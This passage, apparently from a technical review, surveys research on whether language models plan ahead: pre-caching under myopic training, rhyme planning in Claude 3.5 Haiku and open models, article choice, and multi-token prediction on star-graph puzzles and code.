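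The closest replication, by Rofin and colleagues, found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. They trained four-layer transformers on 64-token pieces of simple children's stories, with ten random seeds. The ordinary models reached a loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29, a gap of 0.76. If the gap depended only on model size, it should have been smaller than GPT-2's.

Part of the difference may come from how Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradients. By their description, they cut the gradient after the model has computed the keys and values, whereas Wu and colleagues cut it before. Later losses therefore can't train the key and value matrices in Rofin and colleagues' version, which makes it harder for a model to learn both to read the past and to prepare for the future. Their training runs were also short, at 1,000 steps.

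*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a model that stores a representation of each sentence in a memory. Blocking gradients between sentences, by cutting them where the model writes to this memory, raised its perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0, an increase of about 0.16 in cross-entropy. This increase is close to GPT-2's gap, but the stored representations exist to serve later sentences, so one would expect them to need training for that purpose.

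None of these experiments tests large models on long texts. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) gives some idea of what short passages leave out. When a transformer trained on texts of 4,096 tokens could attend only to the nearest 64 positions, its loss rose by 0.36. This increase is three times GPT-2's myopia gap, though it probably overstates the value of distant context because the model had no chance to adapt to the restriction.

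### Which features need preparation

Rofin and colleagues also asked which features disappear without pre-caching. In one of their toy tasks, the model reads ten random tokens and then must output the one that most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can do this by marking every token that comes right after an "A" in the first layer and counting the marked tokens in the second. Since the tokens are random, the mark doesn't help predict the next token. Ordinary models solved the task almost perfectly, while myopic ones got 76 percent.

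In ordinary text, knowing the previous token helps to predict the next one, so myopic training can still teach a model to record it. Later positions can then use that record to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what came after it. In Kim's experiments, disabling the three attention heads that most strongly recorded the previous token raised the loss on repeated phrases by 0.095 to 0.202, while disabling comparison heads raised it by at most 0.02. In the children's stories, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well on myopic models as on ordinary ones. The exception was a token's position in the story, which ordinary models learned largely through pre-caching.

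A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps predict the next token at some positions, the model will tend to compute it at others too, even where it is useless. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and distinguish it from pre-caching and from breadcrumbs in the strict sense. Myopic training doesn't prevent it. They traced it in a model trained on the board game Othello by splitting each training update into its sources. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the direct incentive from the next token contributed nothing measurable to the model's representation of them. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, circuit sharing probably more.

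For a full-sized language model, Gemma 2 2B, they tested this indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features. They removed one feature at a time at a single position. The more this changed later predictions relative to the next one, the more pre-cached they judged the feature to be. Many of the most pre-cached features related to code, such as class and method definitions. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead, as Pal and colleagues had done, and found that these maps relied less on the pre-cached features than on other features. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

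But these linear maps, like those of Pal and colleagues, may predict a later token using features that predict the next one, whatever else the model has stored. Pre-cached information also doesn't have to identify a later token. For example, a record of which class a piece of code belongs to could help predict hundreds of later tokens without determining any of them. The result does suggest that the information about later tokens that researchers can decode from a hidden state is mostly breadcrumbs, but it is weaker evidence about how much the model pre-caches in other forms.

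### What it costs to do both jobs in one state

If storing information for later interferes with predicting the next token, separating the two jobs should help. Monea and colleagues tested this by adding an extra slot after every token. The extra slot is used to predict the next token, while the token's own slot stores information for later positions. Later positions can attend to storage slots at any distance, but to prediction slots only within 64 tokens. Training keeps both the diagonal and the off-diagonal terms, so it is not myopic, but the two terms mostly apply to different states. At every distance measured, up to 512 tokens, the storage slots received more gradient from later losses than an ordinary model's states did.

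The separated models had a lower loss at all five sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.68 billion. The extra slot also gives these models more computation per token, so a control had the same extra computation but used one slot for both jobs. The separated models beat this control by about 0.02 at every size. The benefit of separation itself therefore hardly changed with scale, and the gap grew because of the extra computation rather than a growing conflict between the two jobs.

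Kim gave storage and prediction separate weights as well, while matching a standard transformer in computation and number of parameters outside the token embeddings. With 92 million such parameters, this reduced the loss by 0.027. Letting every prediction layer read the top of the storage stack reduced it by a further 0.037. The second gain has more to do with the restriction nostalgebraist described, that a layer can read only what the same layer stored at earlier positions.

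These two estimates, about 0.02 and 0.027, are close to GPT-2's local myopia bonus of 0.02. All three numbers measure slightly different things, but they suggest that an ordinary transformer loses little by using one state both to predict the next token and to prepare for later ones. The two estimates don't show how much that preparation helps, because neither Monea and colleagues nor Kim removed the incentive for it.

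Kim's probes also show how different the two jobs are. The top of the storage stack predicted the next token about as badly as a bigram model. In the ordinary transformer, which has to do both jobs in one state, information about the previous token stayed easy to read up to layer 10 of 12, then faded sharply as the state turned into a prediction. This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that their learned prompts recovered later tokens best from the middle layers.

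### Whether myopic models would be easier to interpret

Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position would help predict the next token. A researcher who found an unfamiliar feature would then only have to work out how it helps predict that token.

Circuit sharing weakens this, because a myopic model may compute a feature at one position only because it is useful at another. The researcher would have to check whether the feature helps predict the next token at any position. Myopic training may also worsen the model's predictions too much, particularly if the harm does grow with scale. And it doesn't stop a model from looking ahead when the next token depends on it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that predicting the best move in a chess game probably involves working out the opponent's replies several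 moves ahead.

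## Rhyming couplets: when a coming rhyme shapes the line before it

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to end on a given sound and still make sense. A model could write the line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word at the end, or it could choose the word before starting the line and write towards it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found evidence that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyming word first in at least some poems. Several studies of open models followed in 2026. Three of them found that changing a hidden state at the end of the first line can change the rhyme of the second, but their conclusions differ on whether that amounts to a plan. Later tests, on models of at most 2.6 billion parameters, found that changing the state at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

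### How Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at "rabbit"

The Anthropic researchers prompted Claude with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step. They expected the model to improvise, combining information about the rhyme and the meaning at the end of the line to make "rabbit" more likely.

To trace where the word came from, they used a transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. For the vector h that a feed-forward network receives at one position, a basic transcoder computes

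z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a long list of features, the W and b terms are learned weights, and f typically sets negative values to zero. Training makes the result match the real network's output while leaving most features at zero on any given text. Ideally, each feature then responds to a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes. The Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, in which a feature can also contribute to the feed-forward outputs of every later layer.

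With a transcoder, researchers can calculate how features affect each other on a particular prompt. They replace the feed-forward networks with the transcoder, add back whatever it failed to reproduce, and hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. The direct effects between features are then linear, so each feature's direct contribution to another is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The largest contributions form a feature circuit that leads from the prompt to the output. Because the attention weights are fixed, the circuit doesn't show how features influence which positions the model attends to.

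The model's choice of "rabbit" traces back to the line break after "grab it", before the model had begun the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These contributed to features at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

Such a circuit is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing the features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature from another poem, testing one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

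Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words before the rhyme, replacing a comparison with wording that suits "habit". In the circuit for the word "like", the same features contributed through features for comparisons. This is backward planning, since the representation that leads to "rabbit" also leads to words that prepare for it.

In a larger test, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. This is far above chance, since hardly any of these lines would otherwise end in either word. But the figure covers only the last word of each line. Some of the published lines do lead up to the injected word ("Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green"), while in others it seems added without preparation ("who tried to be helpful and green"). The evidence for backward planning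 therefore consists of a few persuasive examples.

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder didn't capture these features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also notes that the researchers published no numerical steering strengths, so outsiders can't judge how far the injections pushed the model from its normal states.

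### Choosing "an" for the sake of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen began with tasks that require planning only one word ahead. They gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and checked whether the next word was the right article. When the noun needed "a", all the models wrote it more than 80 percent of the time, but "a" is the safe guess. When the noun needed "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, but only the models with at least 14 billion parameters got "an" right reliably.

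A similar task required a verb that agrees with the number after it, as in "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". When one dog remained, models with 8B parameters or more always chose "is", while smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The smaller models could do the arithmetic, because they went on to give the right number in sentences such as "there are 1 dog", but they didn't use the answer early enough to choose the verb.

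Hanna and Ameisen traced feature circuits in the successful models, using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. At the word "is", they found features for "accountant" that contributed to features promoting "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in cases they had originally gotten right. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had gotten wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had little effect. Neither change to the planning features had much effect when the right article was "a", presumably because a model can write the more common article without planning.

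The planning features work largely through intermediate features that promote the right article, not just because the vector for "accountant" happens to promote "an" directly. Changing the planning features had a much weaker effect when all the other features were frozen. This is good evidence of backward planning, but only one word ahead.

The result also doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, no model got the feminine article "la" right more than 60 percent of the time, and changing the few planning features that Hanna and Ameisen could find had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, in which Qwen models are stronger. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun. In a test of only ten sentences, replacing one noun's planning features with another's produced the expected measure word in 20 percent of cases in the smallest model and up to 52 percent in larger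 ones.

Maar and colleagues found planning for articles in all 23 of their models, including some with about a billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", averaged the hidden states at the end of questions about each, and steered with the difference between the averages. Steering towards "heart" made both "heart" and the article "a" more common in the answers. This is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen3 models, because shifting the frequency of "an" is easier than producing "an" correctly in every case that needs it. The prompts also differed, as Maar and colleagues showed the model one example answer with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave a single randomly chosen example.

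But the steering vector could promote "an" or "a" without representing any noun. It is the difference between the hidden states for questions answered by "an eye" and by "a heart", and those answers differ in the next word as well as in the noun. Maar and colleagues tested for this with verbs, on Gemma3 27B. In one question, four of seven keys are lost, so three are left. Steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When they wrote "is" for the model without steering, it never answered "1", so the vector must have influenced the number directly.

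Results on the whole test set were much weaker. Steering from three to one changed the verb in only about 9 percent of cases, and the number in about as many. Steering from one to three changed the verb in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number, as one would expect if the vector mostly carried the verb.

### Where the models keep the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used ten groups of rhyming words, with 105 first lines for each, and generated 1,000 couplets per condition. They steered at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and all but the models weakest at rhyming produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the original one. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, steering towards "-ight" changed the ending of Gemma2 9B's second line from "true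 joy will sing" to "a golden light".

Ma and Rui used activation patching on 14 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and replaced a hidden state in one run with its counterpart from the other. After one successful patch, the model continued the "fright" prompt with "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched all layers at one token. In the five models the table omits, patching at the line break never switched more than 7 percent of second lines.

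| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

The high figures for the last word are weak evidence of planning. At later positions, the model can access "fright" only through the states stored at that token, so replacing these states at every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Even a model that looked back for the rhyme only at the end of the line would then rhyme with "fear", so the column mostly measures how well each model rhymes. Steering at the last word is weak evidence for a similar reason, especially because it worked best in the lower layers, where the state probably still represents mainly the word itself.

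The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If changing only the state at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have copied information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. Ma and Rui found this only in Gemma-3-27B. When they patched one layer at a time, patches at the last word stopped changing the rhyme around layer 30 of 62, while patches at the line break began to change it and reached a rate of 0.63 at layer 33. This test used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 0.78. Steering, which they tested on more prompts, gave the same pattern, with rates of 0.85 to 0.95.

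They traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 (heads are the parallel units of an attention module). They ran the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and recorded what these heads wrote at the line break. Inserting the recorded outputs into an otherwise unchanged run switched the rhyme in 57 percent of cases, which is 90 percent of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The small number of prompts makes the 90 percent figure imprecise, but the result shows a route by which the rhyme reaches the line break.

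Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in Gemma3 27B. They found the same in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. In Gemma2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active on such a word at the end of the first line and on the line break after it. It was inactive on the line break after the second line, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B wasn't active on line breaks at all.

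However, even Gemma3 27B doesn't depend on the line break. The model still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to either the last word or the line break alone. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both, so the information must be available at both positions.

This redundancy makes negative results at the line break harder to interpret. Ma and Rui could decode the rhyme there in many models, most clearly in the largest of each family, but they conclude that only Gemma-3-27B uses it. However, their patch left the line's last word unchanged, and a model that can get the rhyme from that word may not use a conflicting copy at the line break. Blocking attention to the last word would show whether the copy is enough. Still, patches at the last word kept working into the upper layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these models seem to get the rhyme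 directly from the word.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported replicating the Claude result in two much smaller models, because injecting a rhyme-word feature worked at only one position. The paper has since been corrected to state that this position was the last token of the prompt, right before the rhyme. Jacopin later looked for the Claude result in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, including the original two, and found that randomly chosen features also had their greatest effect at that position. A peak at a single position is therefore weak evidence of planning when it comes immediately before the word, but Claude's peak came a whole line earlier.

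When Jacopin injected a word at the line break and let these small models write the whole line, they often wrote that word immediately. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines and had no lasting effect on the rhyme. The choice of features could explain this, since Jacopin selected features that promote a word directly, whereas the Anthropic researchers traced theirs back from a finished line. But patching needs no features, and replacing the whole state at the line break moved the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin rightly describes the mechanism as "not recovered" in these models rather than refuted, since the original rhyme word was still in the context here too.

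### How much of the line prepares for the rhyme

Storing a rhyme sound such as "-ight" at the line break would not by itself be planning in the full sense, because the sound might not affect the line until its last word. A sound would also give the model little to prepare for, since many words share it. The features in Claude stood for particular words, while the open models seem to store mainly sounds. Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light" and could change the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They tested this on only one first line.

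The best evidence that open models prepare for a rhyme comes from a test Maar and colleagues call regeneration. For example, after a line ending in "brick", a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the second line again. If the remaining words lead towards the rhyme, the model should produce a rhyme for "brick" more often than chance. They estimated chance as the average frequency of the other rhyme groups.

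All 23 models performed above chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at about a billion parameters.

The test shows that the line contains clues to its rhyme, but these could come from something other than planning. One possible source is the topic, since a first line that ends in "bright" may lead to a second line about the sky, which then naturally ends in "night". Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, although the steering vector may carry some of the average meaning of the rhyming words. Another possible source is where the line ends. An improvising model might keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit. If the line is cut off just before that word, the rhyme would follow more often than chance even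 if the model chose no earlier word to set it up.

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning differently and found little of it. At the end of each of 985 first lines, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40 percent of cases, while the 14B model normally rhymes about 60 percent of the time. The steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did.

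To test whether the new words helped the model reach the new rhyme, they removed the last word of each line and had the steered model complete both the original line and the one written under steering. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines. By this measure, steering changed the earlier words but did not make them lead to the new rhyme any better.

These results are compatible because the two tests give the model different information about the rhyme. In regeneration, the unfinished line is the only clue, so even slight preparation can raise the score. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the steered state already supplies the rhyme, so preparation affects the result only if it provides further help. A model that is good at fitting a rhyme to any line would show no difference. Hanna and Ameisen's method also missed many rhyme features, which weakened the steering. Running the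 regeneration test on their steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test.

Both studies suggest that models prepare the rhyme mostly late in the line. In the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen found, the model does little planning at the start of the second line. As the line nears its end, certain features become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it retrieves the rhyme. Boosting these features early made all but the smallest model rhyme more than two words too soon, and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing them cut the rhyming rate to below 20 percent on couplets that the models had rhymed correctly.

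Maar and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they influence the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. In four couplets, changing only these two heads reproduced between 59 and 93 percent of the effect of steering. The steered and unsteered lines often differed only in the last few words, for example "every trick" and "sun and rain". Some effects came earlier. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering changed the most likely second word of the line, though the probabilities as a whole shifted little until later.

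This points to planning over short phrases. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promote a specific rhyme word before the model reaches it, such as a "night" feature that is active before "in the night". When they added the "night" feature to an unrelated story, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat became one in which she saw it "in the night". Adding a "dream" feature produced phrases like "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had wording that led up to it.

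Ma and Rui counted only the final rhymes, and their example prompts already contain the opening words of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so they didn't measure backward planning. Their result for Gemma-3-27B shows that the model stores the rhyme at the line break and can use it from there, but not whether the rhyme affects the words between the line break and the final rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, since the same model scored highest on regeneration when it could attend to both the last word and the line break.

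The claim that planning is universal is therefore reasonable if "planning" means storing a rhyme early and writing a line that contains some clues to it. Choosing a particular word before the line begins and building the line around it is a stronger ability, and so far the evidence for it comes mainly from a few lines by Claude.

### Why planning might grow with model size

Larger models do better on most of these measures. They choose "an" and "is" more reliably, and Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. In Gemma-3, probes predicted the rhyme better from the line break than from the first word after it. Ma and Rui found that this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

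Size can't be the whole explanation, because steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, while patching the line break has almost no effect in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models are also better at rhyming, and Maar and colleagues' planning scores rise with rhyming ability, so part of the trend may reflect skill at the task. Among couplets that the models rhymed reliably, the different scores were less closely related, and models that began adapting the line earlier didn't necessarily rhyme better.

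Training data seems to matter as well. Hanna and Ameisen compared Qwen3 models before and after instruction training. Before it, the models were slightly better at choosing "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. After it, they were much better at choosing "is", a task that requires arithmetic. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with those that reduce the training loss most.

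Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning comes late. Backward planning is hard to learn because a model has to represent both the later word and the earlier words that suit it, and these differ from task to task. A model may therefore exhaust easier ways of reducing its loss first. Standard training also penalises a missing plan only lightly. A model that fails to predict "an" is penalised for that one token, but teacher forcing then puts the correct "an" into the text, so the model can still predict "accountant". When a model writes its own text, it has to continue from its mistake. They therefore expect reinforcement learning, where models train on text they have generated, to encourage planning more. Their experiments don't test this explanation, since all the models they compared had already gone through standard training.

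## Multi-token prediction in graph puzzles and in pretraining

Under teacher forcing, failing to plan may add little to a model's training loss. In some tasks, teacher forcing can even prevent a model from learning to plan at all, as Bachmann and Nagarajan showed with a small graph puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). One remedy is to train the model to predict several later tokens from the same prefix. This works well on some puzzles, helps larger models write code and has mixed effects on ordinary text. There is much less evidence on whether it also changes what a hidden state contains.

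### A puzzle with one hard choice

In a star graph, several separate paths lead away from a central start node. The model receives the connections in random order, followed by the goal and the start, and has to write the path from start to goal. Take this prompt:

3 7, 6 0, 7 2, 3 6, goal 0, start 3

Two paths leave node 3. One runs through 7 to 2, the other through 6 to 0, so the answer is 3, 6, 0.

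The hard part is choosing 6 over 7, because both are neighbours of 3 and they differ only in what lies beyond them. The easiest method is to work backwards from 0. The only connection to 0 comes from 6, so 6 must come before it. On a longer path, the model would repeat this step until it reached the start.

Under teacher forcing, everything after this choice is easy, because the training text supplies the correct 6 whatever the model predicted. The model can then find the connection that begins with 6 and copy its other end. On longer paths, the same trick works for every node but the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

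Once a model has learned to copy, the later nodes do not help it learn to work backwards, so it has to learn the whole method from the first node. It gets no partial credit there, because one wrong step anywhere in the chain usually makes the answer wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from so little feedback takes time that grows exponentially with the path's length.

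The experimenters trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent architecture, on 200,000 graphs, then tested them on graphs with the same shape but different labels. The models fitted the training data perfectly, but on test graphs with d paths they were right only about 1/d of the time, as if they had picked a neighbour of the start at random. When the experimenters picked a random neighbour for them, the models followed that path to its end nearly every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

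Writing the answers backwards, from goal to start, made the task much easier, and even small models trained from scratch could then solve it, so the architecture can represent and learn the solution. In the star graph, the model fails at the first step because it did not learn in training how to choose that step. This differs from a more familiar objection to next-token prediction, that small errors accumulate. At an error rate of 1 percent per token, for example, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 percent chance of containing a mistake.

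Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried removing the cheat by replacing the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so that the model had to predict the entire path from the prompt. In most cases the models could not learn to do this even on the training data. On some of the easier graphs, however, they learned to solve new puzzles, and they learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if they worked backwards. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently, but counts its successes as evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure.

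### Scoring several tokens from one prefix

Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The model still receives the correct earlier tokens, but at each position training also scores its predictions of tokens further ahead. For n tokens, the loss is

Lₙ = − Σₜ Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁ … xₜ), with i running from 1 to n

With n = 1, multi-token prediction is ordinary next-token training. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual architecture. A shared stack of layers, the trunk, computes a hidden state for each position, and n heads process that state in parallel. Each head has its own transformer layer, and all of them share the final matrix that turns a vector into token scores.

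At the word "in" from the Madison Square Garden example, training would score one head on "New", another on "York" and a third on "City". No head receives the others' predictions, so if a text could continue with either "New York" or "Los Angeles", the head for the token after next would split its probability between "York" and "Angeles".

The trained model normally generates text with only the next-token head, so multi-token training can improve that text only by changing the trunk. Ordinary training already sends errors on "York" back to the state at "in", but only through attention from the position at "New". The multi-token loss adds a direct route through the extra head, which must predict "York" without "New" as input. In Wu and colleagues' terms, predicting "York" becomes part of the state's own loss, on the diagonal of the gradient.

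In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used parallel heads on star graphs with two paths of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50 percent however many examples the model received. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100 percent with 500,000 examples. At test time, all the models generated one token at a time using the next-token head.

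They also tested two other puzzles. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to assign true or false to seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold. The table gives the percentage of new puzzles the model solved, depending on how many tokens it had to predict at each position in training.

| Puzzle | 1 token | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
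|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The 3-SAT puzzle suits the method unusually well. It has so many conditions that usually only one or two of the 128 possible assignments satisfy them all, so the first value depends on the rest. Seven predicted tokens are probably enough to cover the whole answer. The gain on Countdown is under 5 points. Huang and colleagues report each model's best score from any point in training, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

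### A circuit that works back from the goal

To find out why the extra token helps, Huang and colleagues analysed the smallest star graph, with two paths of three nodes, in a simplified transformer. It has two attention layers and no feed-forward networks, and it keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a running sum. The model trained on two tokens learned a simple circuit. On the puzzle above, the prompt is the sequence 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3, and the circuit works like this:

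1. In layer 1, positions copy the token just before them. The last position, which holds the start node 3, receives the goal, 0. The 0 in the connection "6 0" receives 6.
2. In layer 2, the last position searches for an earlier 0. It finds the one in "6 0" and retrieves what layer 1 stored there, which is 6. A learned penalty stops it from choosing the 0 in the question instead.

The record that 6 came before 0 is an example of pre-caching. Because the connections are in random order, the record doesn't help predict what follows 0 in the list, but the model needs it at the last position.

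A next-token model could implement the same circuit but doesn't learn it. At the start of training, layer 2 attends to all positions equally, so the prediction averages everything layer 1 has collected. The correct node, 6, appears somewhere in the list of connections but never in the position just before the last, which always holds the goal. The gradient therefore pushes layer 1 away from copying the previous token, even though the circuit requires that copying.

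The extra head changes this because its target at the last position, the token two steps ahead, is 0, which is always the previous token in the prompt. In the simplified model, this head reads only the output of layer 1, so its gradient bypasses the untrained layer 2, and layer 1 soon learns to copy the previous token. Layer 2 then only has to learn to match one 0 with another. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling. They prove that training reaches the circuit if it first optimises layer 1 on the extra loss alone, then freezes layer 1 and trains layer 2.

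The proof relies heavily on this tiny example, in which the token two steps ahead is the goal. On the five-node paths, that token is a node in the middle of the path, so the extra head can't be learning to copy the goal. A plausible explanation is that working back from the goal reaches the second node of the path just before the first. Training the extra head would then reinforce most of the computation that the hard choice needs, even if the model still gets that choice wrong.

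The circuit also solves only half of the tiny puzzle, predicting the hard node, 6, but not the easy node that follows. To predict the token after 6, the simplified set-up replaces the start node at the end of the prompt with 6 and runs the model again. Layer 1 still retrieves the goal and layer 2 still finds "6 0", so the circuit outputs 6 again. The gradient is too small to correct this error. A full transformer has room to learn edge copying alongside the circuit.

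### Puzzles without the shortcut

Preventing the Clever Hans cheat can't be the only reason multi-token training helps, because it usually helps even on puzzles that don't allow the cheat. Huang and colleagues replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path branches at every intermediate node, so the previous correct node no longer determines the next one. Next-token models did learn this task, and improved with more data and parameters, but multi-token models still did better in most settings, particularly when data or parameters were scarce.

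The tree doesn't remove every advantage of teacher forcing, though. At the last branch, one of the two options is the goal, and at the branch before that, the model has to look only one step further. These easier choices could teach a next-token model to work backwards a little at a time, which would explain why it succeeds on trees and fails on stars. Huang and colleagues also caution that, with enough data, a model might memorise every possible tree puzzle, so the comparison is most meaningful on smaller training sets.

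Other researchers had less success with multi-token prediction on star graphs. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues found that predicting one extra token was not enough to solve graphs with two paths of length 6 or 8. Four extra heads did not solve the graphs with paths of length 8 either. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2026), Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji tested graphs with more paths. A model with two heads solved graphs with three paths of length 3 but scored only 59 percent when the paths had length 5. A model with four heads solved both, but on graphs with five paths of length 5 it scored 19.5 percent, no better than guessing.

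Yet Huang and colleagues' three-token model perfectly solved graphs with five paths of five nodes, apparently the same kind of graph. They trained it on a million examples instead of 300,000, with a much lower learning rate. Zuhri and colleagues' next-token model scored 0.1 percent on these graphs, far below the 20 percent it could have reached by picking a path at random and following it, so it had not learned to copy connections reliably. Whether multi-token prediction solves a given graph evidently depends on the training set-up as well as how far ahead the model has to look.

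### Training on code and ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes from scratch on at least 91 billion tokens of code. They removed one layer from the trunk for each extra head, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved in one attempt on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short programming tasks.

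| Parameters | MBPP, next token | MBPP, four tokens | HumanEval, next token | HumanEval, four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 billion | 4.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 6.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 billion | 11.1 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.9 | 26.0 | 12.8 | 13.8 |
| 13 billion | 26.0 | 30.5 | 14.1 | 15.8 |

Predicting four tokens hurt the two smallest models and helped most of the larger ones. The benefit was greater in a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text one byte at a time. Training it to predict eight bytes instead of one raised its MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 percent, probably because the next byte is often the next letter of a word that the model can already guess.

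The results on ordinary text were less encouraging. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next two tokens did as well as the next-token model on standard question sets, and one trained to predict four did slightly worse. Both wrote slightly better summaries than the next-token model, but the advantage shrank with more training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model was ahead of the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but behind it after 500 billion.

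Gloeckle and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they tested whether small models could repeat a made-up two-token name from earlier in a story. Two-token training greatly helped models of up to 30 million parameters, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. It also disappeared in all but the smallest models when the researchers switched to training data that taught this kind of copying early. They suggest that the extra loss helps a model discover how to move information between positions, but is a disadvantage once the model can do this.

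If that is right, a multi-token model can score higher because it learned a general skill sooner, even if its hidden states contain no more information about future tokens than those of a next-token model that learned the skill later.

### An argument from mutual information

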